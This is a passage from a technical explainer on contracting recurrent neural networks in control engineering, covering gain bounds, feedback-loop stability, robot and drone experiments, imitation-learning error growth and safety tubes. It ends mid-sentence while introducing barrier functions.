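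To measure sensitivity, the team used gradient ascent: a program repeatedly adjusted two input sequences and the initial state to increase the ratio of output change to input change. A search like this can miss the worst pair, so the largest ratio it finds is a lower bound on the true gain. The prescribed γ is an upper bound. These are the results for RENs whose activations a program can compute in order:

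| Prescribed γ | Largest sensitivity found |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 |
| 20 | 17.5 |
| 40 | 36.7 |
| 60 | 44.9 |
| 100 | 60.6 |
| none (contraction only) | 91.0 |

For the model with a bound of 10, the true gain lies between 8.8 and 10, so the bound is nearly tight. Both models are contracting, but the gain of the contraction-only model is at least ten times the largest gain the search found for the tightly bounded model. Results for general RENs were similar, with gains of 9.1 at a bound of 10 and 85.3 with contraction only. The tighter bounds made predictions less accurate.

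Revay and colleagues also attacked four of the models with a perturbation of total size below 0.05. The ratios of output change to input change were 980, 290, 37 and 8.6. They describe the standard network and the LSTM as very sensitive and the gain-bounded REN as much more robust, so the ratios of 980 and 290 presumably belong to the conventional networks. The other two are close to the sensitivities in the table for bounds of 40 and 10. At a ratio of 980, a perturbation of size 0.05 changes the output by 49 in total, compared with 0.43 at a ratio of 8.6.

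These are the developers' own results from 2021. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) offers a newer comparison, which concerns speed more than robustness. Its design replaces the REN's layer of activation functions with a deep network whose gain is at most 1, and it avoids solving an equation at each step. The paper reports training and running models up to ten times faster than with RENs, with similar performance in system identification, state estimation, control and image classification. Like a REN, the new design can be contracting with or without a prescribed γ. Two of its three developers also developed the REN, so the comparison is not independent.

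### A gain-bounded model on a robot arm

*BoBDeLaN* (Schulze, Shenoy and colleagues, 2026) compares a REN with an LSTM on a seven-joint robot arm that lifts objects of unknown weight. Fifty times a second, the controller predicts the arm's motion a short time ahead, chooses the sequence of torques with the best predicted result, and applies the first. The predictions combine a standard physical model of the arm with a learned correction for the load. A recurrent network turns recent joint positions, velocities and unexplained torques into ten numbers, called the context, which adjust the correction.

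Measurement noise can change the context and therefore the predictions. Contraction alone does not limit the size of this effect, so Schulze and colleagues used a contracting REN with an incremental gain of at most 0.5, measured after scaling each input by its standard deviation in the training data.

They also put a low-pass filter in front of the REN, which lets slow changes through and weakens fast ones. With the settings they give, a 5 Hz oscillation keeps about 14% of its amplitude and a 10 Hz oscillation about 4%. The filter also delays the signal, so after a sudden change, such as the arm picking up a dumbbell, the filtered signal needs about 0.3 seconds to come within 10% of its new value.

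The LSTM in the comparison had the same filter. When the team added oscillations to recordings from the real arm, the REN's context responded less as their frequency rose, while the LSTM's response peaked near 5 Hz.

In simulation, the researchers tried 30 new loads of up to 4 kg with 20 movements each. The median position error was 0.029 radians with the REN, 0.018 with the LSTM and 0.066 with no learned correction. But the REN predicted the unexplained torques better than the LSTM and moved the arm more smoothly. With loads of 5 to 8 kg, heavier than any in training, the two learned controllers had almost the same median position error, 0.066 and 0.065 radians.

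The real arm had to pick up a 3 kg dumbbell and then a 2 kg one. The team ran this task with and without artificial 5 Hz and 10 Hz oscillations in the torque signals fed to the recurrent network.

| Controller | Position error (rad) | Velocity error (rad/s) | Torque error (Nm) | Acceleration (rad/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learned correction | 0.033 | 0.048 | 2.97 | 0.82 |
| LSTM | 0.015 | 0.071 | 1.85 | 2.35 |
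| REN | 0.026 | 0.042 | 0.97 | 1.13 |
| LSTM, disturbed | 0.018 | 0.317 | 4.00 | 13.78 |
| REN, disturbed | 0.025 | 0.055 | 1.31 | 1.70 |

The disturbance made the LSTM-controlled arm shake, with almost six times the acceleration, while the REN-controlled arm changed much less. This is good evidence that the REN design was less sensitive on this task. But the team did not test a REN with contraction alone, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the gain bound from the effects of contraction or other differences between the networks. The F16 results are more informative about the gain bound's separate effect.

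The LSTM kept the arm closer to its planned position even with the disturbance. A small incremental gain limits how much a disturbance can change the output, but the output may already have been wrong. For example, a model that always outputs zero has an incremental gain of zero, however inaccurate it is. Schulze and colleagues bound the torque prediction error by the sum of the error without the disturbance, which their theory doesn't limit, and the additional error that the disturbance causes.

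Even the bound on the additional error is incomplete in practice. It requires a limit on how sensitive the predicted torque is to the context, and the REN's guarantee does not cover that part of the system. The researchers estimated this limit from the highest sensitivity in their recorded data, and they acknowledge that it could be higher elsewhere. Their guarantees also concern total or long-run average changes, so they do not rule out a brief large error in the torque.

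The bound also assumes that the arm makes the same movement with and without the disturbance. On a working robot, a different context leads to different torques, which change the movement and therefore the later measurements. Schulze and colleagues state that their result does not guarantee stability or accurate tracking in that closed loop.

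## What happens to the guarantee in a feedback loop

The definition of contraction compares two trajectories that receive the same inputs, but a working controller's outputs influence its later inputs, an arrangement engineers call a closed loop. Suppose two copies of the cold-store controller start in slightly different states, each controlling its own identical store. Their cooling commands differ slightly, so the stores' temperatures drift apart and the controllers receive different thermometer readings. The controller's contraction inequality is still true, but it no longer applies to these two trajectories. Whether the loop is contracting depends on everything in it, including the store.

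### Two contracting parts that diverge together

Two simple models, each driven by the other's state, show what can go wrong:

x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + c y(t),  y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) + c x(t).

Each model alone is contracting with α = 0.5 and K = 1, whatever the value of c. If we connect them with c = 1 and start two copies of the pair that differ by 1 in both x and y, each step multiplies both differences by 1.5, and they reach about 58 after ten steps. With c = 0.2, each step multiplies the same differences by 0.7, and they fall to about 0.03 after ten steps. No initial difference shrinks more slowly, so this pair is contracting with α = 0.7.

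The parts have the same contraction constants in both cases but different incremental gains. Each part has a gain of 2c, because a lasting change in its input eventually changes its state by c/(1 − 0.5) times as much. The product of the two gains is 4 when c = 1 and 0.16 when c = 0.2. George Zames proved in 1966 that a loop of two stable parts is stable if the product of their gains is below 1, a result known as the small-gain theorem. *React to Surprises* (Barbara, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses an incremental version, in which two contracting parts form a contracting loop if the product of their incremental gains is below 1.

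To see why, let X and Y be the total sizes of the differences in x and y over any number of steps. The gain bounds give X ≤ γ₁Y + a and Y ≤ γ₂X + b, where a and b depend only on the initial differences. Substituting the second into the first gives

(1 − γ₁γ₂) X ≤ a + γ₁b.

If γ₁γ₂ is below 1, the inequality limits X however long the loop runs, so the differences must die out. If γ₁γ₂ is 1 or more, the inequality does not limit X.

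A loop can fail this test and still be contracting. If we change the second equation to y(t+1) = 0.5 y(t) − c x(t) and set c = 0.8, the gain product is 2.56, but the gap shrinks to 0.94 times its size at each step because the two parts now counteract each other. Many useful controllers work this way (a warmer store gets more cooling), so many good loops fail the small-gain condition.

### Models that run on their own predictions

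A predictive model can form a closed loop even when it isn't connected to a machine. If the room model takes only the heater's settings as input, two copies on the same schedule receive the same inputs however long they run. But some forecasting models also take the latest measured output as an input. In training, that measurement comes from the records. When the model forecasts many steps ahead, no measurements exist yet, so the program feeds the model its own last prediction instead.

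One example is the model x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + 0.6 u(t), which takes the latest temperature as u and outputs x as its prediction. With recorded temperatures, the effect of its initial state halves at each step. When the model runs on its own predictions, u equals x and the update becomes x(t+1) = 1.1 x(t), so an initial error of 0.01 grows past 1 in 49 steps. If we replace 0.6 with 0.4, the factor becomes 0.9 and the error shrinks toward zero. The small-gain condition gives the same answer in both cases. Because the output goes straight back to the input, the rest of the loop has a gain of 1, so the model's own gain must be below 1. That gain is 1.2 with the coefficient 0.6 and 0.8 with 0.4.

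### Rounded and sampled outputs

A model that generates text or chooses among fixed commands turns its output into a discrete symbol, which then becomes its next input. A simple example is x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + s(t), where s is 1 if x is zero or positive and −1 otherwise. Trajectories that start at 0.001 and −0.001 are 2.001 apart after one step and end up near 2 and −2. Starting closer to zero shrinks the initial gap but not the final one, so no overshoot constant K can work for this loop. The step from −1 to 1 has infinite incremental gain, so no bound on the model's gain could make the small-gain argument apply.

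Fine rounding does less damage if the loop without rounding is contracting. Suppose the forecasting model with coefficient 0.4 receives its last prediction rounded to the nearest tenth. Two rounding errors differ by at most 0.1, and we can treat this difference as a disturbance. The eventual gap between two trajectories is then at most 0.4 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.4. The trajectories need not meet, because 0.16 and −0.16 are both resting points of the rounded loop, and they are 0.32 apart.

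If the program draws symbols at random, the contraction inequality applies to two copies only until they draw different symbols, because their inputs then differ. Suppose the copies share their random numbers and have a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing different symbols at the first step. As long as they agree, they receive the same input and the gap between their states shrinks. If the gap and the chance of disagreement both halve at each step, the chance that the copies ever disagree is at most 1/1,000 + 1/2,000 + …, or 1 in 500. With independent random numbers, they can disagree at the first step even if their states are identical.

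### Cutting the loop when the plant is known

Limiting gains is one way to certify a loop. Another is the Youla construction, which control engineers developed for linear systems in the 1970s. It prevents the network's outputs from influencing its later inputs, but it requires a good model of the plant, the physical system that the controller acts on. Wang, Barbara and colleagues (2021) combined this construction with RENs in *Learning over All Stabilizing Nonlinear Controllers for a Partially-Observed Linear System*.

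The designer starts with a linear plant whose equations are known and a linear controller that already stabilizes it. The controller includes an observer, a copy of the plant's equations that runs alongside the plant and uses each measurement to correct its estimate of the plant's state. The network receives only the differences between the actual measurements and the observer's predictions. The controller adds the network's output to its own command.

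The plant and the observer receive the same total command, so it cancels when we subtract their equations. The observer's error therefore depends on noise, disturbances and its own starting value, but not on the network's output. The network takes the observer's prediction errors as input, so its output drives the plant but does not affect its own later inputs.

For example, let the plant be x(t+1) = 1.2 x(t) + u(t), with an exact measurement of x. Without control, any deviation grows by 20% per step. Suppose the base controller commands −0.7 times the estimated state and the observer's error e halves at every step. The "network" simply multiplies its input by q, which is contracting because it has no memory at all. If it receives the measurement itself and q = 0.8, deviations grow by a factor of 1.3 per step. If it receives the surprise instead, the loop becomes

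x(t+1) = 0.5 x(t) + (0.7 + q) e(t),  e(t+1) = 0.5 e(t).

This converges for every q, although a large q increases the temporary deviation.

Barbara and colleagues state the general result that, for a known linear plant, any contracting network with a finite incremental gain gives a contracting loop. Conversely, every controller that makes the loop contracting with a finite gain can be written in this form.

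The cancellation fails if the model of the plant is wrong. If the true coefficient in the example is 1.3 and the observer still uses 1.2, the error equation becomes e(t+1) = 0.5 e(t) + 0.1 x(t), so the error depends on the state again and the feedback loop returns. In the long run, each step multiplies deviations by about 0.94 when q = 0.8, so they still shrink, but by about 1.48 when q = 8, so they grow. The small-gain condition guarantees that deviations shrink under this model error for any contracting network with an incremental gain below 1.3.

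Barbara and colleagues also tested RENs that receive the measurements directly. They trained controllers for an unstable two-state linear plant on 100-second simulations. The directly connected RENs sometimes made the loop unstable during training. Some trained ones seemed to stabilize the plant for 100 seconds, but the loop became unstable in longer simulations. The Youla versions remained stable. In another experiment, they used a linear cart-and-pole model whose pole could weigh from 0.14 to 0.35 kg, while the base controller assumed 0.2 kg. They limited the REN's gain using the small-gain condition, and the loop was stable over the whole range. When they added an LSTM to the same base controller instead, the loop became unstable with light poles.

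The result carries over to nonlinear plants if the controller measures the whole state, has an exact model and starts from a suitable base controller. It can fail when the controller relies on an observer and the plant has unknown disturbances. Barbara and colleagues give the example x(t+1) = 0.5|x(t)| + u(t) + w(t), with an observer that copies the plant but leaves out the disturbance w. The network outputs zero for surprises up to 0.5, and its output falls by 5 for each unit above that. Because of the absolute value, the command does not cancel in the error equation.

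When the disturbance w is 0, the simulated trajectories converge. When w = 2 at every step, one starting point leads to a resting state near −1.44, while another leads to a cycle through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. The loop is therefore not contracting, even though the plant, observer and network each are. A weaker guarantee still holds, which limits the eventual gap between trajectories to some multiple of the largest disturbance.

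### Joining a controller and an observer

Gokhale and colleagues certify another kind of loop, for plants that may be nonlinear and unstable on their own. In linear control, engineers can design a controller as if it knew the full state, design an observer separately, and connect the two. This is the separation principle. Their nonlinear version, in continuous time, has four conditions:

- With the true state available, the controller makes the plant contracting, at some rate c_K.
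- The controller's command changes by at most a fixed multiple of the change in its estimate, and the plant's rate of change is similarly limited in its response to the command.
- The observer's equations match the plant's exactly whenever its estimate is correct.
- The observer is contracting at some rate c_O for any commands and measurements.

Under the third condition, the plant's true state and the observer's estimate are both trajectories of the observer, driven by the same commands and measurements. This restores the common input that contraction requires, so the estimation error shrinks at rate c_O. The plant then behaves as if the controller received its true state, apart from a disturbance that fades with the error.

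The theorem explicitly bounds the effect of a wrong initial estimate. Suppose both rates are 1 and the two limits in the second condition multiply to 5. If the plant starts at its equilibrium and the estimate is off by 1, the bound on the plant's deviation is 5t e^(−t), which rises to about 1.84 at t = 1 before decaying.

Every trajectory of the combined loop converges to one equilibrium, but Gokhale and colleagues point out that the loop need not be contracting. The designer also has to know the plant's equations and how its state produces the measurements. Gokhale and colleagues derive separate error bounds for designs based on a slightly wrong plant parameter.

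### A drone with a learned correction

The quadrotor controller in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* applies the Youla idea to a nonlinear machine. A conventional controller computes the acceleration needed to follow a planned path, and a REN with 32 states and 256 activation functions adds a correction. The REN receives the planned path and the difference between the drone's actual state and the state a flight model predicted from the previous step.

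The stability proof assumes that the controller knows the drone's full state, that the flight model is exact, and that the conventional controller already makes the loop contracting. It also assumes that disturbances are bounded and do not depend on the state. Under these assumptions, the prediction error equals the disturbance, so the REN's output cannot affect its later inputs. If the model is inexact, the prediction error also depends on the commands, which creates a feedback loop that could destabilize the drone. For this reason, the paper describes gain bounds as essential when the model is inexact.

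The researchers trained the REN in simulation, then tested it on a modified drone or under a strong external force. They compared it with the conventional controller alone and with a predictive controller that solves an optimization problem at every step. Each test used 30 paths. The table gives the average position error, excluding crashes, with the crash rate in brackets.

| Change | Conventional | Predictive | Conventional + REN |
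|---|---|---|---|
| 50% more drag | 0.74 m (7%) | 0.73 m (0%) | 0.67 m (0%) |
| 30% less mass | 0.71 m (3%) | 0.73 m (3%) | 0.59 m (0%) |
| 30% more mass | 0.89 m (7%) | 0.78 m (10%) | 0.62 m (0%) |
| 15 N force | 0.65 m (7%) | 0.71 m (27%) | 0.34 m (3%) |

The REN version also had the lowest error when a real drone flew a racing path in strong wind. The nominal proof does not explain these good results, because it assumes an exact model and the changes in mass and drag violate that assumption. The flight tests also did not include an unconstrained network in the REN's place, so it is hard to tell how much the contraction guarantee contributed.

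The assumption about the conventional controller is also questionable. On a circular path that required more thrust than the motors could produce, the drone under this controller followed a trajectory described in the paper as chaotic. One of the 30 flights with the REN crashed under a 15 N force, which is about twice the drone's weight.

### Stable experts and unstable imitators

All these constructions rely on knowledge of the machine being controlled. Imitation learning often does without it. A program is trained to choose actions like those in recordings of an expert controlling the machine. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that small errors can compound exponentially even when the machine is very stable both on its own and under the expert's control.

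Their stability condition adds to contraction a limit on the effect of differing inputs. For any two starting states a and b and any two input sequences, it requires

|x_a(t+1) − x_b(t+1)| ≤ C ρ^t |a − b| + Σ C ρ^(t−k) |u_a(k) − u_b(k)|,

where ρ is below 1 and the sum runs over all steps k up to t. In the first two rows of the table, both the plant alone and the plant under the expert satisfy this condition. H is the number of steps in the task, and the error on the expert's own trajectories is the baseline.

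| Plant alone | Plant with expert | Learned policy | Error when the policy acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| stable | stable | smooth, without memory, any randomness the same in every state | in the worst case, grows at least like 1.05^H, up to a cap |
| stable | stable | smooth on average, with more general randomness | in the worst case, grows exponentially or falls more slowly with extra data than the baseline |
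| may be unstable | stable | any, including policies with memory | in the worst case, grows at least like 2^H, up to a cap |

When H is 100 steps, 1.05^H is about 130. The lower bounds concern the hardest plant in a specially built family, so they do not imply that every imitator fails. Because a recurrent controller has memory, it is covered by the third row but not the first. The third row applies to plants with enough state variables, and the number needed grows with the logarithm of H.

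The proof uses two plants that look the same in the expert's recordings. In one version, with two state variables, the recordings show deviations only in the second variable, so the learner can copy the expert's response to those but has to guess how to respond to deviations in the first. The guessed response, a, is the change in action per unit of deviation. Once the learner has copied the rest, each step multiplies the size of a deviation in the first variable by |1.5 + a| in one plant and |a − 0.875| in the other. No value of a makes the deviation shrink in both plants, because a would have to be between −2.5 and −0.5 for the first and between −0.125 and 1.875 for the second.

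Each plant is stable if the controller does nothing. In the first plant, the second variable pulls the first one back, but the expert cancels this pull and replaces it with a direct correction. The imitator learns to cancel the pull without learning the correction. In simulations of a related plant, Simchowitz and colleagues found that random actions eventually did better than all the learned policies they tested.

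If the plant under the learned policy meets the stability condition, the errors do not compound exponentially, and the execution error is at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the baseline, where L limits how strongly the policy responds to the state. With C = L = 1 and ρ = 0.9, this bound is 30 times the baseline, however long the task. A designer who knows the plant can in principle search only among policies that stabilize it.

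Simchowitz and colleagues also suggest two remedies for an unknown plant. One is to use more complex policies, including ones that vary over time or commit to several actions at once. The other is to collect expert data that cover a wide enough range of states around the usual trajectories. They prove that with such data, smooth policies, and an expert that stabilizes the plant, the error grows at most in proportion to H, apart from a term for gaps in coverage. Rounding the actions to discrete values does not help, because the rounding error can itself compound exponentially.

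Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) turned these suggestions into more specific guarantees in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. If the plant is stable on its own, the policy can choose a sequence of actions, called a chunk, and carry out the whole sequence before observing the state again. The policy cannot react to new deviations during a chunk, and the plant's own stability has time to shrink them.

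For example, let C = 1 and ρ = 0.5, both for the plant and for the loop that the policy predicts, and let the policy's response to the state be at most 1. After a chunk of n steps, the gap is at most 0.5^n + n × 0.5^(n−1) times its earlier size. This factor is 1.5 for a single step, which allows growth, but about 0.56 for a chunk of four. To get the smaller factor, the policy has to carry out all four actions, not just predict them and use the first.

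If the plant may be unstable on its own, Zhang and colleagues instead change how the data are collected. In some recordings, they add small random disturbances to the expert's actions but store the actions the expert intended, so the training data include the expert's recoveries. They leave the other recordings undisturbed, because a policy trained only on disturbed trajectories can have an error that more data do not remove. Their analysis still assumes that the plant and the policies are smooth and that the expert stabilizes the plant.

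## Why contraction does not keep trajectories within safety constraints

Making the whole closed loop contracting, including the cold store, doesn't guarantee that the store will stay below its maximum temperature. This constraint defines a safe set of states, and a trajectory satisfies it only if all its states lie in that set. Contraction limits the distances between trajectories whether or not they stay in the safe set.

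### Moving every trajectory by the same amount

Take any contracting model f and any fixed vector c, and define a new model:

x(t+1) = f(x(t) − c, u(t)) + c.

If the old model is in state x(t) at each step t, the new model, started at x(0) + c and given the same inputs, is in state x(t) + c. Shifting two trajectories by the same vector does not change the difference between them, so the new model satisfies the contraction inequality with the same K and α.

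Under a constant input, the old model settles at some state x*, and the new model settles at x* + c from every starting state. If p is any state outside the safe set and not on its boundary, setting c = p − x* makes every trajectory of the new model converge to p, including those that start deep inside the safe set. Both models have the same constants, so those constants alone are not enough to prove that trajectories stay in the safe set.

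For example, the model h(t+1) = 0.5 tanh(h(t) − 10) + 10 + u(t) has α = 0.5 and K = 1, the same as h(t+1) = 0.5 tanh(h(t)) + u(t), but with u = 0 it settles at 10 instead of 0. If 10 violates the safety constraint, a smaller α would not help, because trajectories would still converge to 10, only faster.

To shift every state trajectory of a REN by a constant vector c, a designer only needs to change the biases, replacing b_x with b_x + c − Ac and b_v with b_v − C₁c. Violating a limit on the output is even easier, since adding a constant to b_y shifts every output by that constant.

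### Properties of one trajectory and properties of pairs

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2010) describes this difference in general terms, distinguishing requirements that can be checked on one run of a program at a time from requirements that concern sets of runs. The paper's focus is security, where "the program never writes to this file" is a requirement on single runs. "Secret inputs do not affect what the public sees" requires comparing runs with different secrets, because any single output might look harmless.

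"The temperature never exceeds the limit" is a requirement on each trajectory separately, so a single trajectory that exceeds it refutes the requirement. Contraction is a requirement on pairs of trajectories, and refuting it takes two that receive the same inputs but don't converge as the inequality requires.

Neither requirement implies the other. The moved tanh model is contracting but leaves the set |h| ≤ 1. The earlier model h(t+1) = 2 tanh(h(t)) is not contracting, because it has two stable equilibria, but it never leaves the set |h| ≤ 2.

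### Adding a tube to a reference trajectory

Contraction can still provide much of a safety proof if the designer supplies the location of one trajectory. In the original model, h(t+1) = 0.5 tanh(h(t)) + u(t), let the safe set be |h| ≤ 1. With a constant input u = 1, every trajectory converges to 1.448, which is outside the safe set. With u = 0.3, every trajectory converges to about 0.55, which is inside it.

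Suppose a disturbance of at most 0.1 is added to the input at every step. By the perturbation bound, the disturbed state eventually stays within 0.2 of the undisturbed one. The reference trajectory here is the constant state 0.55, so the tube of radius 0.2 around it runs from 0.35 to 0.75, which is inside the safe set.

The general procedure is to compute one reference trajectory, calculate the tube's radius from the contraction constants, and check that the whole tube satisfies the constraint at every step. One simulation then covers infinitely many starting states and disturbances.

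The check also has to allow for the initial distance r between the real state and the reference. If L is the model's one-step sensitivity to its input and δ is the largest disturbance, the gap after t steps is at most

K [α^t r + (1 − α^t) Lδ/(1 − α)].

The bracket is a weighted average of r and Lδ/(1 − α), so it never exceeds the larger of the two. In the example, K = L = 1 and the safe set ends 0.45 above the reference. The proof therefore covers every start within 0.45 of the reference, roughly every state from 0.1 to 1.

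This proof can fail if the overshoot constant is larger. With K = 3 and everything else the same, the long-run tube would have a radius of 0.6 and reach 1.15. The model might still be safe, but the contraction bound would no longer prove it.

The tube must stay within the safety limit along the whole reference trajectory. Suppose the planned input is 0.9 for one step and 0.3 from then on. Starting at 0, the reference goes to 0.9, 0.66, 0.59, and eventually settles at 0.55. If the initial state may be off by 0.1, the gap after one step can be 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.15. The reference is 0.1 below the limit at that step, so the plan fails the check even though its final state is safe.

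The limit on the disturbance matters just as much. A constant disturbance of 0.1 makes the model settle at about 0.70, and a single disturbance of 0.5 would then push it to 1.10. Contraction brings the state back below 1 at the next step, but the state has already violated the constraint. In the cold store, such a disturbance could come from a door left open longer than the designer allowed for.

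### Tubes for a plant known only from data

The calculation above assumes the model describes the plant exactly. Chou, Ozay and Berenson, in *Model Error Propagation via Learned Contraction Metrics for Safe Feedback Motion Planning*, extend it to a plant whose equations are unknown. They train one neural network to predict the plant's motion, another to supply a contraction metric and, in some cases, a third to act as the controller. They treat the difference between the plant and the learned model as a disturbance.

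This disturbance can be measured only at the training points. To bound it elsewhere, Chou and colleagues estimate how fast the model's error can change as the state and command change. If the error at a training point is 0.01 and it can change by at most 0.006 per unit of distance, then half a unit away it is at most 0.013. The plan may use only states and commands within a chosen distance of the data, called the "trusted domain".

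A wider tube lets the plant move farther from the data, where the model may be worse, and a worse model widens the tube. The bound accounts for this feedback by reducing the contraction rate. In Chou and colleagues' example of a simple car, the learned model contracts at a rate of 0.09 per unit of time, and the constants they report imply that about 0.03 remains after the correction. For a six-state quadrotor, the same formula gives a corrected rate of about −0.06. With a negative rate, the tube grows exponentially and the guarantee is useful only for short plans, a limitation they acknowledge.

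Their planner builds a route from short segments. It computes the tube along each candidate segment and rejects the segment if the tube touches a mapped obstacle or leaves the trusted domain. Contraction determines the tube's width, but the planner enforces the safety constraint through this check.

The guarantee rests on several assumptions:

- The plant is deterministic, and the training data contain no noise.
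- Some controller can make the plant's trajectories converge exponentially to a planned one, at least in the region that matters for the task.
- The estimated constants, such as the rate at which the model error can change, are not too optimistic.

The third assumption makes the safety guarantee probabilistic. Chou and colleagues estimate each constant by drawing many batches of samples, recording the largest value in each batch, and fitting a distribution for extreme values. They add a margin so that each estimate is high enough with probability 0.975. The overall safety probability is the product of these probabilities, or about 0.88 for the car and the quadrotor, which each need five estimates.

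This 88% figure is the probability that the estimates are valid, not the share of trips that are safe. The designer makes the estimates once and uses them for all trips. If they are valid, every plan is safe under the other assumptions, but if one of them is too low, many plans may have tubes that are too narrow.

Chou and colleagues tested the method in simulation on the car, the quadrotor and a rope (22 state variables) that a robot drags by one end. They compared it with planners that used cruder error bounds or ignored the trusted domain. The table gives the number of trials in which the system left its predicted tube.

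| Error bound and region | Car (50 trials) | Quadrotor (65 trials) | Rope (10 trials) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance-based bound, trusted domain | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average training error, trusted domain | 6 | 14 | 10 |
| Largest training error, trusted domain | 0 (no plan found in 19) | no plan found in any trial | 6 |
| Largest training error, anywhere | 48 | 32 | 10 |
| Distance-based bound, anywhere | 43 | 65 | 9 |

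The most informative row is the last, which uses the same kind of error bound as the first but lets the planner leave the region where the constants are valid. The system then leaves its tube in most trials. The full method had no failures in 125 trials, which is encouraging but is a weak test of the probability statement. A method with a 1% failure rate would still have a 28% chance of passing all 125.

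### A limit on the control signal

Revay and colleagues give an example in which stability and a constraint have different kinds of support. The task is to reduce the effect of sudden disturbances on a known linear plant while keeping the control signal u between −5 and 5. They put a randomly generated REN into the Youla construction and fit only the REN's output map.

The closed loop is contracting for every disturbance, regardless of the fit. The limit on u is a constraint in the fitting problem, and the program can impose it only on a finite set of test signals. The training signal has 25,000 steps and holds each disturbance for 50 steps, so it contains about 500 disturbance levels, all between −10 and 10. A disturbance of 12, or one that changes every five steps, is outside this set, so u might exceed 5 even though the controller would remain stable.

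The nonlinear controller used the limit well on the test disturbances, responding strongly to small ones and more cautiously to large ones. A linear controller has to respond in proportion to the disturbance, so keeping to the limit under large disturbances also made it respond weakly to small ones, and it did not drive the output to zero.

A limit on commands is one of the easier constraints to guarantee. This plant is stable without any control, so the designer could clip the network's output at −5 and 5. Clipping never increases the difference between two signals, so the loop would remain contracting, and the limit would hold for every disturbance. Clipping can't guarantee a limit on the plant's state, such as the temperature of the store, because the program affects the temperature only through the command it sends to the compressor.

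### Robot motions with a separate obstacle module

Robots that learn movements from demonstrations have to recover from a push and also avoid hitting things. In *Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems*, Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues (2024) designed a contractive network for recovery and attached a separate module for avoiding collisions.

The network learns a velocity field f, which assigns a velocity f(x) to every position x. It outputs a matrix J(x) rather than the velocity itself, and the program uses J(x) to compute −(J(x)ᵀJ(x) + εI) for a small positive ε. The computed matrix is meant to be the Jacobian of f, which describes how the velocity changes between nearby positions. The computed matrix is negative definite for any weights, and if the Jacobian of f is negative definite in this way everywhere, nearby trajectories approach each other. To get the velocity at x, the program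 starts with a velocity at an anchor point and adds up the changes along the straight line from there to x.

That last step can fail when there are two or more coordinates. A field of matrices is the Jacobian of some function only if certain derivatives of its entries agree, and the network does not enforce this. Suppose that J(x) is e^(x₁/2) times the identity and that the anchor is the origin, with zero velocity. The intended Jacobian at (0, 10) is then −1 times the identity, apart from ε. But the velocity that the program computes has a Jacobian with rows (−1, 0) and (−5, −1) there, and two nearby trajectories separated in the direction (1, −1) initially move apart at a rate of 1.5. So the construction does not guarantee contraction for every choice of weights, although Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues state that it does. Their trained models may still be contracting. In a test on two-dimensional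 handwriting motions, the average distance between five trajectories from nearby starting points fell steadily with their method but not with three others.

Contraction does not constrain the anchor velocity, so the translation argument applies even where the field is contracting. In one dimension, with the anchor at 0 and a constant Jacobian of −2, the robot settles at 0.5 if the anchor velocity is 1 and at 5 if it is 10. Training fits this velocity to the demonstrations, so an obstacle absent from them has no influence on it.

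The obstacle module, which Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues take from earlier work by Lukas Huber and others, multiplies the velocity near an obstacle by a matrix G(x). This matrix scales the part of the velocity along the line from the obstacle by 1 − (1/Γ)^(1/ρ) and the part parallel to the surface by 1 + (1/Γ)^(1/ρ). Γ measures distance, equalling 1 at the surface and growing outward, and ρ sets how early the robot reacts. With ρ = 1, the velocity towards the obstacle is halved at Γ = 2 and falls to zero at the surface, where the velocity parallel to the surface is doubled.

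This prevents a collision whether or not the velocity field is contracting. It requires the obstacle's position and shape, which the network does not learn. The 2024 version protects only the robot's hand. Beik-Mohammadi and colleagues say that to protect the rest of the arm, the module would have to include the robot's body and the network would have to learn joint motions.

### How an obstacle can rule out contraction

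The 2024 paper states that the modified field is still contracting. *Extended Neural Contractive Dynamical Systems*, by Beik-Mohammadi, Hauberg and colleagues, qualifies this claim because an obstacle makes a hole in the free space, which may make a globally contracting field impossible.

For example, suppose the target is the origin of a plane and a round obstacle of radius 1 is centred at (3, 0). Two trajectories start behind the obstacle, at (6, 0.01) and (6, −0.01). One passes above it and the other below, and by symmetry they pass its centre at the same time. They are then at least 2 apart, which is at least 100 times their initial distance. Starting them closer together makes this ratio arbitrarily large, so no overshoot constant K can bound it. A trajectory that starts exactly at (6, 0) heads straight for the obstacle and never gets past it.

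According to the extended paper, trajectories that start in the same connected part of the free space still contract. The two trajectories in this example start in the same connected part, so the claim cannot hold with a fixed K. They converge after passing the obstacle, which may be enough for a robot, but the contraction certificate's convergence bounds no longer apply to the whole movement.

If an obstacle has a hollow, the modified field can have extra resting points there, where the robot stops without reaching its target. The extended paper adopts a known remedy, which adds a sideways velocity when the robot is about to stop. The designer has to choose the direction, and the best choice depends on the task.

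The extended version also treats positions far from the demonstrations as unsafe because it assumes the demonstrator avoided dangerous places. It learns a compressed representation of the movements and uses it to define a measure of distance that grows away from the data and near obstacles. The resulting boundary did not match the obstacle's real boundary at first, so the researchers added a scaling factor to correct it. Where the safety boundary lies therefore depends on both the learned representation and this correction.

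In the experiments, trajectories of the modified field went around a circle that completely blocked the demonstrated handwriting path and still reached the target. A real robot arm moved its hand around a cylinder, and in the extended study it avoided an obstacle while grasping an object. These results show that the module can work with a learned velocity field on a real robot. Neither paper reports the number of obstacle trials, the collision rate or the clearance, so they give no estimate of the module's reliability.

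The collision argument also assumes that the arm follows the commanded velocity exactly and that the program updates that velocity continuously. In the extended study, computing the velocity once took about 20 milliseconds for eight-dimensional data, and an obstacle moving at 1 metre per second travels 2 centimetres in that time.

### Barrier functions

A barrier function certifies the safe set directly. It assigns a number b(x) to every state, which is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. Suppose that for every safe state and every allowed input, one step of the model satisfies

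b(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − η) b(x(t))

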